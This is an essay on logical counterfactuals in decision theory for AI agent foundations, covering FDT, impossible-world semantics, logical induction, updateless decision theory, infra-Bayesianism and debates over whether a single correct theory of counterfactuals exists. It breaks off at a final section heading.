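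The agent could do the same and ask what would happen if she used a different decision procedure. Yudkowsky and Soares consider this variant and reject it. Newcomb's predictor has modelled the procedure the agent really uses, so if she imagines only that she runs another one, the prediction doesn't change and she reaches the same answer as CDT. To get the right answer, she has to imagine that everyone who predicts her real procedure predicts that it behaves like the other one, which is the supposition she was trying to avoid.

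They are not discouraged, because they think the difficulty is technical rather than philosophical. Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, although either the conjecture or its denial is probably a contradiction. And an FDT agent needs to answer only a narrow kind of question, such as how a predictor's guess would change. But the comparison is weaker than it looks, because a mathematician doesn't know whether the conjecture is true, whereas an agent that has already worked out its own output has to suppose something it knows to be false.

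### What changes and what stays fixed

*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) compares the rival theories by how much of the real world an agent using each one alters when it imagines taking an option. An agent using evidential decision theory (EDT) alters a great deal, one using CDT as little as possible, and one using FDT an amount in between. To apply FDT, one therefore has to say what changes along with the program's output and what does not.

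This is easy with two identical copies. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015), a MIRI paper, describes an agent playing one round of the prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. In the paper's diagram, a single node represents the output of the shared program, with an arrow to each player's action. Setting the node to "defect" makes both players defect, while the rules of the game and the arithmetic that turns actions into payoffs stay fixed. The agent therefore compares a payoff of 2 for cooperating with 1 for defecting, and cooperates.

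Two systems can be alike in some way without a change in one implying a change in the other. Suppose a calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink. If someone had bought a green one in Paris, the one in Tokyo would still be pink. But Yudkowsky and Soares hold that if both are calculating the same sum, both displays depend on its answer, even if the calculators have different designs.

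The trouble starts when two programs compute the same thing in different ways. Suppose one program adds the whole numbers from 1 to 100 one at a time, and another multiplies 100 by 101 and halves the result. Both return 5,050. If the adding program had returned 5,051, then by the reasoning about calculators, the multiplying program should have returned 5,051 as well. But then either 100 × 101 isn't 10,100, or half of 10,100 isn't 5,050. Changing either fact changes every other calculation that uses it, perhaps including the one that works out the agent's payoff. If we change neither, the multiplying program still returns 5,050, and two programs that provably agree now disagree. A usable supposition has to change the multiplying program's output without changing how the payoff is calculated, but nothing in arithmetic determines where the changes should stop.

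The agent also has to find the other program in a model of the world that may describe only molecules. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* asks whether an agent would still recognize its own algorithm in an opponent if that algorithm were written in another programming language or deliberately obscured. Computer scientists have proved that no general method can decide, for every pair of programs, whether they compute the same function, though methods exist for restricted classes of programs.

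Many opponents match the agent only some of the time. Suppose the opponent does what the agent does 80 per cent of the time and the opposite otherwise. The diagram now needs an arrow from the agent's program to the opponent's action and another from a source of randomness. With the payoffs above, the agent gets

$$\text{cooperate: } 0.8 \times 2 + 0.2 \times 0 = 1.6 \qquad \text{defect: } 0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 3 = 1.4$$

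and cooperation stays ahead as long as the opponent matches more than 75 per cent of the time. The sum is easy because the description of the opponent mentions the agent. Most programs whose behavior resembles the agent's do not mention it. The opponent might come from the same developer, or might rely on a rough idea of how such agents behave. Demski and Garrabrant float the idea that an agent has complete "logical control" over exact copies, and that its control falls off sharply as the correlation weakens. They then ask how this would work, and don't have an answer.

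The agents that search for proofs were partly an attempt to avoid this labor. A search through every proof will eventually find each copy of the agent, however well disguised, and derive what the copy does, so nobody has to draw a diagram. This makes the program very short, and the approach would work well if the search didn't also find spurious proofs. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* says it is unclear whether it even makes sense to ask which laws of logic a program would have broken to return a different output, or how breaking them would affect other programs.

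### How philosophers treat impossible suppositions

Philosophers of language faced this problem before anyone wanted to build such an agent. On the standard account of counterfactuals, developed by David Lewis and Robert Stalnaker, "If Maria had left her umbrella at home, she would have got wet" is true if, among the possible worlds where she leaves it at home, she gets wet in all those most like the actual world. This works well for ordinary counterfactuals. But there are no possible worlds in which 6,288 + 1,048 is anything except 7,336, or in which a program returns something other than what it does return. When there are no such worlds, every claim is trivially true in all of them. So if a program doesn't return 2, "if the program returned 2, the box would be empty" and "if the program returned 2, the box would be full" are both true.

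Vacuism, the orthodox account, holds that every counterfactual with an impossible supposition is trivially true. Lewis defended it casually, with the remark "If that were so, anything you like would be true!" Timothy Williamson gives an example in *Counterpossibles in Semantics and Metaphysics*. Whales are mammals by nature, so presumably they could not have been fish. Vacuism therefore makes it true that if whales were fish their behavior would be different, and also true that it would be the same. Even if vacuism is right as an account of English, an agent couldn't use it to choose, because it assigns every possible payoff to every option the agent won't take.

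Many philosophers find vacuism hard to accept. "If 2 and 3 made 6, then 2 and 3 would not make 6" doesn't seem true just because its supposition is impossible. The usual alternative is to add impossible worlds. Kocurek and Jerzak's *Counterlogicals as Counterconventionals* sets out a version in which an impossible world is a set of sentences that need not be consistent. A function picks the closest worlds, possible or not, in which the supposition holds. Some of these conditionals are then true and others false, as people expect.

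For the two programs that return 5,050, however, the problem becomes which impossible world is closest. One set of sentences has both programs returning 5,051 and leaves the payoffs unchanged. Another has the adding program returning 5,051 and the multiplying program returning 5,050. Both qualify as impossible worlds, and the formal account leaves open which is closer. One popular constraint makes every possible world closer than any impossible one, but it doesn't rank these candidates because they are all impossible. The function that picks the closest worlds has to settle what Yudkowsky and Soares left to the diagram, and someone still has to specify that function, just as someone has to specify the diagram.

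Kocurek and Jerzak instead read the impossible supposition as being about words. They start from the philosopher W. V. Quine's complaint that someone who denies a law of logic has only changed the subject. If a man insists that a sentence can be both true and not true, he probably doesn't mean by "not" what other people mean by it. They compare this to the argument about Pluto. In 2006 astronomers adopted a definition of "planet" that excludes it. Someone who says "If Pluto were a planet, Ceres and Eris would be planets too" keeps the solar system as it is and varies the definition. So Kocurek and Jerzak judge a sentence relative to a world and a set of conventions, and they let the supposition shift either one. On their view, a counterfactual that contradicts logic has a non-trivial meaning only when it shifts the conventions, including those for words like "not" and "or", and the vacuists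 are right about it otherwise.

Kocurek and Jerzak are mainly concerned with suppositions that contradict logic itself, whereas "this program returned 2" contradicts arithmetic, but they suggest that their approach extends to impossible suppositions generally. The approach explains well how people can talk sensibly about such suppositions, but it is harder to get what an agent needs from it. Redefining what counts as this program's output doesn't move the money, just as redefining "planet" doesn't move Pluto. Kocurek and Jerzak do allow a supposition to change the world and the conventions together, which they need in order to explain why it seems true that astronomers would struggle to keep up with so many planets if Pluto counted as one. Similarly, an agent could let "this program" refer to another program that does return 2, and then ask how the world would differ. That supposition would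 be coherent, but the agent would still have to choose the other program and specify what else would change with it.

### Prices for statements that nobody has proved

Before an agent works out what its program returns, it considers both answers possible, and one might hope to use this uncertainty in place of a counterfactual. The agent would be logically uncertain, meaning unsure about facts that already follow logically from what it knows. Standard probability theory cannot represent this state because it assigns probability 1 to all such facts.

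"Logical Induction" (Garrabrant et al., 2016) presents the best-known theory of logical uncertainty, which treats probabilities as prices in a market. Each day an algorithm sets a price between 0 and 1 dollar for shares in mathematical sentences, and a share pays 1 dollar if its sentence is true. A separate process slowly publishes theorems. The traders are programs that run in polynomial time, which means reasonably fast, and buy and sell shares based on the prices. A trader's holdings have a possible value for each way of assigning truth and falsehood to the sentences that fits the theorems published so far. A trader exploits the market if the value it might reach grows without limit while the amount it might lose stays bounded. The market meets the logical induction criterion if no such trader exploits it.

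Consider sentences of the form "the nth digit of π is a 7", where n is so large that nobody can compute the digit by the day the price is due. As far as any fast program can determine, a tenth of these digits are 7s. If the market keeps pricing these shares at 20 cents, a trader that sells one share each day collects 20 cents and pays out a dollar about one time in ten, so it gains 10 cents a day on average. By choosing its stakes carefully, it can keep its possible losses bounded while its winnings grow. The criterion forbids this, so the prices must settle near 10 cents, long before anyone computes the digits.

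Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable algorithm can meet the criterion, though theirs is far too slow to use. They also prove that the prices in any market that meets it converge to a consistent set of probabilities and, along the way, come to reflect any pattern a fast trader could have profited from. Their work is a large advance as a theory of unproved mathematical statements.

It doesn't supply counterfactuals, and the trading criterion shows why. The obvious way to get the chance that the box is empty if the program returns 2 is to divide one price by another:

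$$\frac{\text{price of "the program returns 2 and the box is empty"}}{\text{price of "the program returns 2"}}$$

Suppose the market has become nearly certain that the program returns 1, and "the program returns 2" costs 0.0001 dollars. If "the program returns 2 and the box is empty" costs 0.00009 dollars, the agent thinks that the box would be empty with probability 0.9 if the program returned 2. If it costs 0.00001 dollars, the agent thinks the probability is 0.1. This difference may determine the agent's decision, yet a trader who knew which price was right would gain less than a hundredth of a cent per share by correcting it. Traders keep the prices sensible, and they have less and less reason to correct this one as the program's output becomes clear. Once the output is certain, both prices are zero and the ratio between them is undefined. A year after the logical induction paper, Yudkowsky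 and Soares still reported that they had no formal definition of conditional probability that works with false logical sentences.

### Choosing a policy from early beliefs

Logical induction also fits badly with updateless decision theory (UDT), which relies on logical counterfactuals too and chooses a policy before making any observations. Demski and Garrabrant use a card game to explain the appeal of choosing so early. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and she may show it to Bob. Bob then states a probability p that the card is high. Alice loses p² dollars whatever the card is, and Bob's payoffs make honesty his best strategy.

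Suppose Alice draws a low card. If she shows it, Bob says 0 and she loses nothing, so showing it looks obviously right. But if Alice always shows low cards, Bob will know that a hidden card is high, and he will say 1 and cost her a dollar. That policy loses her 50 cents on average. If she never shows her card, Bob always says 0.5 and she loses 25 cents every time. If Alice follows UDT, she picks this second policy in advance and sticks to it even when she holds the low card. An agent that decides afresh after each observation cannot keep its card secret in this game.

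The method works because Alice can list the possible observations before she starts. Her initial beliefs cover the high card and the low card, and seeing a card only rules one of them out. A logical inductor starts with nearly arbitrary prices, and over time its beliefs gain new structure as well as ruling out possibilities. Those early prices need not reflect how its program relates to another player's program. If UDT uses them to pick a policy, it commits to a choice made in ignorance. If it waits for better prices, the inductor may by then have computed what the agent will do, and the problem with zero probabilities returns. An agent could use the prices from some day in between, but there is no principle for choosing which day. Demski and Garrabrant list the combination of updatelessness with logical uncertainty as a separate open problem, called logical updatelessness. In their account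 the difficulty is general, because an agent smaller than its world has to think of new possibilities as it goes along, so its earlier self never knew enough to make all the decisions.

Logical uncertainty also changes games. Two players who have a minute to think about each other can first work out what each would do with one second to think, then with two seconds, and so on. They learn from these smaller versions of the game, so a game they play only once starts to resemble a repeated one. Repeated play can sustain cooperation where one-off players would defect, but the folk theorem in game theory shows that it can also sustain many bad outcomes.

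One of them is remarkably bad. Suppose each player suspects that the other follows this strategy: cooperate 1 per cent of the time as long as the other player is following the same strategy, and otherwise never cooperate. With the payoffs given earlier, two players who both do this, and whose rare cooperative moves are independent, each get on average

$$0.0001 \times 2 + 0.0099 \times 3 + 0.0099 \times 0 + 0.9801 \times 1 = 1.01$$

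A player who deviates expects the other never to cooperate again, and so expects a payoff of at most 1. Staying gives 1.01, so neither player deviates, although they could each have had 2. Each defects 99 per cent of the time because of the other's threat.

Each player believes that if she tried anything else, the other would stop cooperating altogether. This counterfactual belief is at fault, if anything is, since both players compute their expected payoffs correctly. Neither ever tries anything else, so the beliefs are never tested, and each helps make the other correct. Imaginary devices called cooperative oracles would steer players away from such outcomes, but only if every player had access to one. Players can compute something weaker by reasoning about each other, but a less scrupulous opponent can then exploit them. Nobody has found a way to avoid terrible coordination without leaving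 an agent too easy to exploit.

### Doing without logically impossible worlds

Jessica Taylor thinks the search for logical counterfactuals is a mistake. No one has given a good account of them, and there is reason to expect that no one will, because reasoning about an incoherent world eventually reaches a contradiction. But she accepts that something has to replace them. She considers a robot that learns its source code is A. It feels able to take action X or action Y, and it takes X. Later it runs A on what it had observed and finds, as expected, that A returns X. Taylor asks in what sense the robot could have taken Y.

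Her first alternative is that the robot couldn't have acted differently, and that there is no fact about what would have happened if it had. The only facts are what the robot does and what it sees. Its apparent choice was just its uncertainty, while deciding, about which action it would take. It can still pick an action by working out what each one would logically imply, as the proof-searching agents do. This view needs no strange worlds, but it inherits everything that goes wrong with proof-searching agents, including spurious proofs. It also leads to a kind of relativism. An observer with more computing power already knows that the robot will take X, so for the observer every conditional about the robot taking Y is vacuously true. The robot and the observer then have trouble agreeing even on whether X was a good choice.

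Taylor came to prefer her second alternative, on which an agent's source code depends on its policy. The same code can't produce two different policies, so if the robot had taken Y after seeing that its code was A, its code would not have been A but some other program, B, and the robot would have seen B. The puzzle arose only because the robot tried to change its action while keeping its code. This supposition doesn't contradict logic, but it does require a different past. If the code is different, the programmers must have written something different, and something earlier must have led them to do so.

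A critic pressed her on what those other worlds would be like. Suppose a robot has learned over a lifetime that turning left is more rewarding than turning right, and it now asks what would happen if it turned right. It has to imagine a world that produced a robot which turns right despite that experience. Such a world might differ from this one in many ways, and in some of these worlds turning right might be very rewarding. Say a tenth of them are much more rewarding than the real one. Some of the imaginary robots have an exception in their code, such as "turn right if you have done so on fewer than a tenth of your turns". Once the real robot has turned left more than nine times in ten, one of those robots, in one of the more rewarding worlds, turns right. The real robot would like to be that robot, so it turns right too. It never learns to turn left reliably, even though any simple learner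 would solve this problem. The critic admitted to describing the robot's reasoning loosely.

Taylor replied that any account has to imagine something odd here. Either the robot isn't really maximizing what it seemed to maximize, or, as logical counterfactuals require, a robot that perfectly maximizes left turns goes right. She found the second much stranger. She also saw a resemblance to the smoking lesion problem, because the robot treats its choice as evidence about what sort of robot it is. Another commenter suggested keeping the differences small by making B exactly like A except that it returns Y in this one situation. This can be made precise, and the commenter's work on causal models of programs includes running code that does it. But a patched program may not be the right thing to imagine when a predictor has studied the original.

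No theorem shows that either alternative's agent chooses well. Taylor says that the theory of policy-dependent code isn't worked out. She claims only that it has the relative advantage of avoiding the obstacle of incoherence, and that seems right. We would still have to answer the critic's objection before letting such an agent make a real decision.

### Agents that plan for the worst

In 2020, Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began publishing a more mathematical approach called infra-Bayesianism. While an ordinary Bayesian agent has one probability distribution over ways the world could be, an infra-Bayesian agent has a set of them. It doesn't guess which one applies, and it judges each policy by its worst expected result across the set.

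Pessimism of this sort turns out to handle Newcomb's problem. Suppose the predictor is perfect. The agent considers a world where the predictor foresaw one box and filled box B, and another where she foresaw two boxes and left it empty. If the agent takes one box in the empty world, the prediction was wrong, which can't happen. Instead of calling this a contradiction, Kosoy and Appel stipulate that the agent then receives an infinite reward, an outcome they call Nirvana. The worst case never includes an infinite reward, so worlds with mistaken predictions drop out:

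| Policy | Box B full | Box B empty | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | infinite | $1,000,000 |
| Take both boxes | infinite | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The agent takes one box without ever supposing that a program returned something other than what it returns. It doesn't need a diagram of logical dependence either, but the two worlds and the Nirvana rule serve the same purpose, and somebody has to write them into the agent's hypotheses.

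More has been proved here than for Taylor's proposals. Kosoy and Appel gave a rule for updating on observations that gives the agent no reason to abandon its original plan, which was one of the aims of UDT. In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025), they prove limits on how much an agent can lose, compared with the best decision, while it is still learning which of its models is right. Each model assigns a set of probability distributions to every decision, and an adversary may choose any distribution from the set. The bounds assume that the true distributions always lie within the sets given by one of the models. This is much weaker than the usual assumption that one of the agent's candidate distributions is exactly right. But such an agent learns from experience how its decisions relate to its surroundings. The theorems don't show how an agent could read an unfamiliar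 program and work out that the program contains a copy of itself.

### Agents that predict their own actions

The remaining line of work starts from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learner. AIXI considers every program that could be generating its observations, weights each n-bit program by 2⁻ⁿ, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. Demski and Garrabrant use it as their main example of an agent that stands outside its world, like Alexei with his video game. AIXI is uncomputable, so it can't be part of any of the computable environments it considers.

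An obvious repair is to make the agent predict its own actions along with its observations, as if one program produced both. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Cole Wyeth and Hutter study a variant of AIXI that does this, with mostly negative results. They take failures that people had long alleged informally against AIXI as a model of an embedded agent, state them precisely, and prove that they occur in this framework.

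Alexander Meulemans and colleagues are more optimistic about the same idea. The agents in their *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) are also uncertain about what they will do, and they have to resolve this uncertainty like any other. An agent that knows others run similar algorithms can treat its own action as evidence about theirs. The paper shows that this allows forms of cooperation that agents separate from their environment can't achieve. It also shows that idealized agents of this kind can form consistent predictions of one another. This is hard to achieve because if every agent's beliefs have to include the truth about the other agents, whose beliefs are in turn about that agent, there may be no set of beliefs that meets this requirement.

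All of this assumes agents with far more computing power than any real machine. It also avoids logical counterfactuals the way EDT does, by conditioning on an action. A prior that covers every program gives every action a nonzero probability, so the agent never divides by zero. But Demski and Garrabrant's warning about cosmic rays applies here too, because the agent's expectation for an action it is nearly certain not to take can be well defined and still be unreasonable.

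## Whether there is one correct theory of counterfactuals

None of these proposals has won general agreement. Researchers may not have found the right theory of counterfactuals yet, or there may be no single right theory, only treatments that suit different purposes. In the second case, it makes no sense to tell engineers to wait for the right theory before they build AGI.

### Ideal reasoners and ideal engines

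People who expect to find such a theory sometimes compare ideal reasoning with an ideal heat engine. In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot asked how much work any engine could get out of heat as it flows from something hot to something cold. In modern terms, the largest share of the heat that an engine can turn into work is

$$1 - \frac{T_{\text{cold}}}{T_{\text{hot}}}$$

where both temperatures count up from absolute zero. An engine that takes in heat at 500 kelvin and gives off waste heat at 300 kelvin can turn at most 40 per cent of it into work. The formula doesn't mention steam, pistons or fuel, so it holds for engines that nobody has designed yet. Real engines fall short of the limit, and engineers can measure by how much.

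A theory of ideal reasoning would describe a similar limit for minds. Real systems would fall short of it, though more capable ones would tend to come closer. The theory would have to include an account of counterfactuals, since a reasoner can't choose well without comparing what would happen under each option. On this view, a definitive account of counterfactuals exists whether or not anyone has found it, just as the limit on the efficiency of heat engines existed before Carnot discovered it.

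Richard Ngo, who works on AI safety, named this outlook "realism about rationality" in September 2018, according to *Something like realism about rationality*, a wiki page on the debate. Realists think intelligence is more like momentum than like evolutionary fitness. Momentum is mass times velocity for both planets and tennis balls. Fitness is indispensable in biology, but nobody can write a short equation that gives an animal's fitness from its traits, because the effect of nearly every trait depends on the environment. A thick coat, for example, helps a fox in the Arctic and harms it in the Sahara. Ngo counted belief in an ideal decision theory among the signs of realism. He doubted realism himself, partly because human brains and neural networks are messy.

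The comparison with fitness still leaves room for a good theory, because biologists have built good theories on fitness without being able to calculate it for a particular fox. The theory of kin selection, for example, explains why animals make sacrifices for their relatives. The wiki page therefore gives a sharper version of the question, which is whether a theory of rationality could be precise enough for people to build further layers of theory on it. With such a theory of counterfactuals, someone could prove theorems about bargaining, or about trust between copies, and take the definition of a counterfactual for granted. Anyone who proves such a theorem now usually has to supply a diagram or a set of hypotheses with it.

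Messy brains don't rule out a simple theory either, since a simple problem can have complicated solutions. The schoolbook way to multiply two n-by-n tables of numbers is simple and takes roughly n³ steps. Other methods take only about n^2.8 or n^2.4 steps but are far more complicated, even though the definition of multiplication is the same. Counterfactual reasoning could likewise have a short definition of the right answer and very untidy ways of getting near it quickly. Realists still have to show that the short definition exists. Ngo, who once doubted realism, now holds a view very close to it.

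In *Agent foundations*, Alex Altair (2025) compares the field to computer science, where people needed some experience of the world to think of a computing machine but could then work out much of the theory of computation without experiments. One commenter replies that computation may be unique in how neatly mathematics describes it, and that people remember the elegant ideas that later proved useful and forget the many more that didn't. Another replies that most experiments produce nothing useful either, and that Turing machines, information theory and Einstein's account of simultaneity all came from this kind of thinking.

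In the 1930s Alonzo Church, Alan Turing and others proposed definitions of what a machine can compute. The definitions looked quite different but turned out to cover exactly the same functions. That agreement is a large part of why people think these researchers discovered the concept of computability rather than invented it. Theories of counterfactuals have not converged like this, and CDT and FDT still imply opposite choices in Newcomb's problem. This doesn't refute realism, since people often disagree before a discovery, but realists don't yet have this kind of evidence for their view.

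One alignment researcher was unsure whether any reasoner corresponds to Carnot's engine, and thought that even if one did, people were unlikely to find it, understand it in depth and use it to improve machine learning before somebody built powerful AI by other means. This doubt about time is compatible with the theory being necessary. The researcher accepted that more capable systems should be harder to exploit. For example, a system that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will keep paying a little for each swap, and one would expect capable systems to stop doing this. But CDT and FDT agents can both have consistent preferences among outcomes and still choose differently in Newcomb's problem, so pressure toward consistent preferences doesn't select a theory of counterfactuals.

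### Leong's circle

Chris Leong's argument concerns what could justify a theory of counterfactuals. In *$1000 USD prize* he lays it out roughly as follows.

1. David Lewis held that other possible worlds exist as fully as this one. If that is absurd, as Leong thinks, then counterfactuals must be at least partly a human construction.
2. They might be a construction we can't avoid, because our nature makes us understand the world this way. In that case we can only look at the world through them and describe carefully what we find.
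3. Or they might be a somewhat arbitrary system that people adopted to get around in the world. In that case we justify the system by imagining that we had adopted various ways of thinking, and noticing that one of them would be useful in a wide range of circumstances.
4. But that justification uses counterfactuals twice, once to imagine other ways of thinking and once to imagine other circumstances.
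5. Either way, we can't say what counterfactuals are without already having the concept.

In Newcomb's problem, for example, someone might defend a rule under which the prediction changes along with the agent's choice by arguing that agents who adopted it would end up richer than agents who adopted the rival rule. This defense relies on claims about what would happen if agents adopted each rule, and at least some of those agents are imaginary.

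The first step is open to question, because one can reject Lewis's worlds and still think that something in this world, such as the laws of physics, makes counterfactuals true. Leong reaches his circle only after setting this possibility aside.

Leong considers another objection in a footnote, that needing counterfactuals to justify using them is different from being unable to understand them without already having them. He replies that someone without the concept could manipulate symbols correctly but wouldn't understand what they were doing. Even describing the procedure requires statements like "if given this string of symbols, do that". He adds that performing well across many circumstances is both part of what counterfactuals are and the reason to use them.

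The reply is only partly convincing. A table that pairs every input with an output is an ordinary mathematical object and involves no counterfactuals. Counterfactuals come in when someone claims that a particular machine follows the table, including for inputs it will never receive. So Leong is right that we need counterfactuals to talk about real machines, but it is less clear that we need them to write down a theory.

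### Evolution as a way out

The prize went to tailcalled's *Some thoughts on “The Nature of Counterfactuals”* (2022), which tries to start from something that isn't counterfactual. For tailcalled, causality is real and counterfactuals are made up. On this view, the universe began in an orderly state and has developed according to fixed laws. A counterfactual is a deliberately altered copy of that process, which people use to ask questions about it.

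Natural selection acts on huge numbers of organisms that actually exist and have slightly different DNA, some of which reproduce more than others. Creatures that reason about causes leave more descendants and become common. This account describes only what happened, not what would have happened otherwise, yet it explains why people came to think in counterfactuals. The post admits that the explanation is more enlightening if one adds that these creatures spread because of how they reason, and that this addition may bring back Leong's circle.

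The post also sketches a proof that designers should want CDT. Suppose a designer can run either of two programs. They give the same outputs except in some situations where only one of them follows CDT. In those situations CDT picks the output with the highest expected utility, so the designer expects more from the program that follows it. The proof needs three assumptions:

- the program affects the world only through its outputs;
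- it has unlimited computing power;
- the designer cares only about consequences.

None of these is realistic, by the post's own account. For instance, if the program's code is on a public website, others can read it and predict what the program will do. The program can then face Newcomb-like problems, where the proof no longer applies.

A commenter objected that comparing decision theories already requires a decision theory. This seems right about the proof, which scores programs by the effects of their outputs with everything else held fixed, just as CDT scores actions. The evolutionary story does better, but it gives no guidance on the hard cases. Our ancestors had neighbors who could guess what they would do, but none who could read their source code or run a copy of them. Evolution can explain why we hold the weather fixed when we think about umbrellas, but not what a program should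 hold fixed when it thinks about its copies.

Another commenter suspected that people blame counterfactuals for trouble that comes from self-reference. The usual example on LessWrong is a counterfactual about one's own behavior, and self-reference causes paradoxes in many other settings. This explanation fits the five-and-ten problem, where the spurious proof works only because the agent reasons about itself. But it doesn't cover the two programs that both return 5,050, one by adding and one by multiplying. Neither program refers to itself or to the other, yet it is still unclear what to change when we suppose that one of them had returned something else.

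### Whether the circle matters

The circle may be real but not unique to counterfactuals. In the discussion under *$1000 USD prize*, one reader called it a case of the problem of the criterion, an old puzzle about knowledge. To sort true beliefs from false ones we need a good method, but to recognize a good method we need some true beliefs to check it against. If this applies to all knowledge, counterfactuals pose no separate mystery. Leong agreed that we always have to reason from where we are, but he still thought counterfactuals were a harder case than most concepts because they turn up everywhere, whereas we can explain what a chair is without presupposing chairs.

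But we use logic everywhere too, and although nobody can justify its rules without reasoning, mathematicians still agree about nearly all proofs. So there may still be a correct theory, even if this kind of circularity prevents anyone from establishing it from a neutral starting point. If definitive answers had to meet that standard, no question could have one. The same reader granted that some questions remain, such as why we use these counterfactuals and not others, and an agent needs an answer to that one.

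Leong later found a way to make progress despite the circularity. In *Getting Unstuck on Counterfactuals*, posted in July 2022, he discusses an argument by Stephen Casper. Casper imagines someone outside the universe who uses CDT to decide what source code an agent inside it should run, and concludes that the agent should run FDT. Leong treats this as a step towards reflective equilibrium, which we reach by adjusting principles and judgments to each other until they fit. The argument looks self-defeating, because we shouldn't trust CDT's recommendation if CDT is mistaken. But we have to begin with some way of reasoning, and it's acceptable if it leads us to a better one.

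A weakness of this method is that its answer can depend on when the question is asked. A designer who picks the code before Newcomb's predictor examines it can cause the predictor to fill box B, so CDT recommends code that takes one box. But if a follower of CDT switched to FDT when she was already standing in front of the boxes, she would lose $1,000 by CDT's reckoning. CDT therefore recommends a successor in one case and rejects it in the other. People who start from different theories, or from the same theory at different times, may settle on different answers, each acceptable by its own standards. An equilibrium would count as a definitive answer only if most reasonable starting points led to it.

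### What the world settles

Even if people invent counterfactuals, they can't invent them freely. *Is Causality in the Map or the Territory?* makes this point with an electrical circuit. (On LessWrong the "territory" is the world and a "map" is somebody's model of it.) Connect a 1,000-ohm resistor to a supply that holds the voltage at 1 volt, and a current of 1 milliamp flows. Connect the same resistor to a supply that holds the current at 1 milliamp, and the voltage across it is 1 volt. The measurements are identical. But suppose someone puts in a 2,000-ohm resistor instead:

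| Supply | Voltage after the swap | Current after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Holds voltage at 1 volt | 1 volt | 0.5 milliamps |
| Holds current at 1 milliamp | 2 volts | 1 milliamp |

An engineer would say that voltage causes current in one circuit and that current causes voltage in the other. Anyone can check this by swapping the resistor and seeing which quantity changes, so it isn't a matter of taste. People do choose which questions to ask, such as asking about voltage rather than the number of protons in the wire, but the circuit determines the answers.

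A commenter pointed out that "anyone can swap the resistor" is itself a counterfactual unless somebody actually makes the swap. The post's author conceded this and agreed that counterfactuals ultimately belong to the map. On this view, they are still far from arbitrary, because a map has to match the territory to be useful, and one that does is useful for almost any purpose. Similarly, probabilities describe someone's uncertainty, but a forecaster who gives rain a 90 per cent chance every day in the desert is still doing badly.

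This seems the most plausible account of ordinary counterfactuals, but it helps less with the disputed ones. We learn about resistors by swapping them, but nobody can make a program return a different output on the same input. The author also noticed where simple causal models tend to go wrong. A person who turns up a thermostat can say that the dial heats the room, although the temperature also controls the heater in a feedback loop. In every example the author had met where the useful model had a different causal structure from the underlying machinery, the system involved either feedback or a part that modelled the rest. Newcomb's predictor is a part of the world that models the agent. Physical causes may therefore be the least reliable guide to the right counterfactuals in the very cases that agent foundations researchers care about.

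### Operations on a model of the world

Some people think that once we know how a mind imagines things, there is nothing more to learn about counterfactuals. The commenter on Leong's announcement who would build an AGI first and teach it about Newcomb's problem afterwards gave an account of this kind. In this account, a brain learns a model of the world, and counterfactual reasoning is a family of operations on that model. Asked whether a rainbow-colored tree would have green leaves, a person pictures the tree and checks the leaves. Memories of cartoons suggest rainbow leaves, while knowledge of photosynthesis suggests green ones. The stronger influence determines the answer, and its strength depends on how well it has predicted things in that person's life, so the explanation doesn't rely on any claim about the nature of counterfactuals.

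A wrong answer then calls for an ordinary explanation. When an image classifier mistakes a dog for a cat, engineers look at its training data rather than conclude that some philosophically superior way to classify images would never make such mistakes. The commenter viewed bad choices in Newcomb's problem the same way, and expected to trace them to the person's ideas about free will or the predictor.

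Leong was not satisfied. He thought CDT and FDT differed in kind, because CDT changes only what comes after the act, while FDT also changes the prediction made before it. He also wanted to build something that reasons better than people do, which requires being able to tell good reasoning from bias. The commenter replied that which counterfactuals to use for decisions was a question for decision theory, and conceded that the answer might be the kind FDT uses.

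That concession brings back most of the original problem. A mind with a good imagination can picture taking both boxes and finding a million dollars in box B. It can also picture taking both and finding box B empty. It imagines both correctly, and nothing about how it imagines them determines which picture it should use to choose. The world-model account may describe well how people imagine things, but it doesn't remove the need for a standard. It suggests, though, that the standard might come from somewhere other than a theory of counterfactuals.

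### Perhaps there is no core

A more thorough skeptic, commenting in another forum discussion, suspected that questions like these never get answers. Removing one grain of sand from a heap leaves a heap, but if we keep removing grains, eventually there is no heap. Philosophers have argued for centuries about where it stops being one, and perhaps the word "heap" just has no exact boundary. The word "counterfactual" may not have one either. We may judge what would have happened by using a jumble of instinct and experience that can't be summarized in much less than everything people know. In that case, every precise definition would fail in some cases, and different definitions would fail in different cases.

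The skeptic gave the example of telling an AI to produce a cure for cancer and do nothing else. The AI has to distinguish the consequences that are part of producing a cure from those that are extra. Any cure will put some people out of work and allow some patients to live and commit crimes. One formula seems unlikely to sort all such consequences the way we would.

The record in agent foundations fits this suspicion fairly well. The chicken rule blocks spurious proofs but fails at the troll's bridge, and EDT, which handles Newcomb's boxes, refuses to smoke in the lesion case. But a hard problem that someone will eventually solve would also produce a string of failures. A proof of impossibility would be much better evidence. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow published a proof that no way of combining voters' rankings of three or more candidates can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions.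 Someone might similarly list what we want from an agent, including that it takes the ten-dollar bill, takes one box, smokes and crosses the bridge, and prove that no rule for evaluating actions meets every requirement. A definitive answer, as we have been using the term, would then be impossible, but designers would know that they had to choose which failure to accept.

A more relaxed way to do without a core is to stipulate a starting point. Leong had suggested that circular justification might seem acceptable compared with the alternative, a point at which no further justification is available. The commenter who argued with him in January 2022 thought such a point was good in a mathematical system, a physical theory or a whole theory of knowledge, as long as it is clearly marked. Mathematicians routinely stipulate in this way. For about two thousand years they tried to prove Euclid's parallel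 postulate from his other assumptions. In the nineteenth century they found that geometry also works without it, and today they simply state which geometry they are using.

On this view, designers choose a theory of counterfactuals. They specify how the system should evaluate its options, and no one has to discover whether that rule is true. The rule can still be unsuitable. If the designers never considered copies of the system, and it later meets some, someone may have to change the rule. A stipulated rule is therefore definitive only for the situations it was meant to cover, and whether the system stays within them depends on the system and its surroundings.

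### Conventions have consequences

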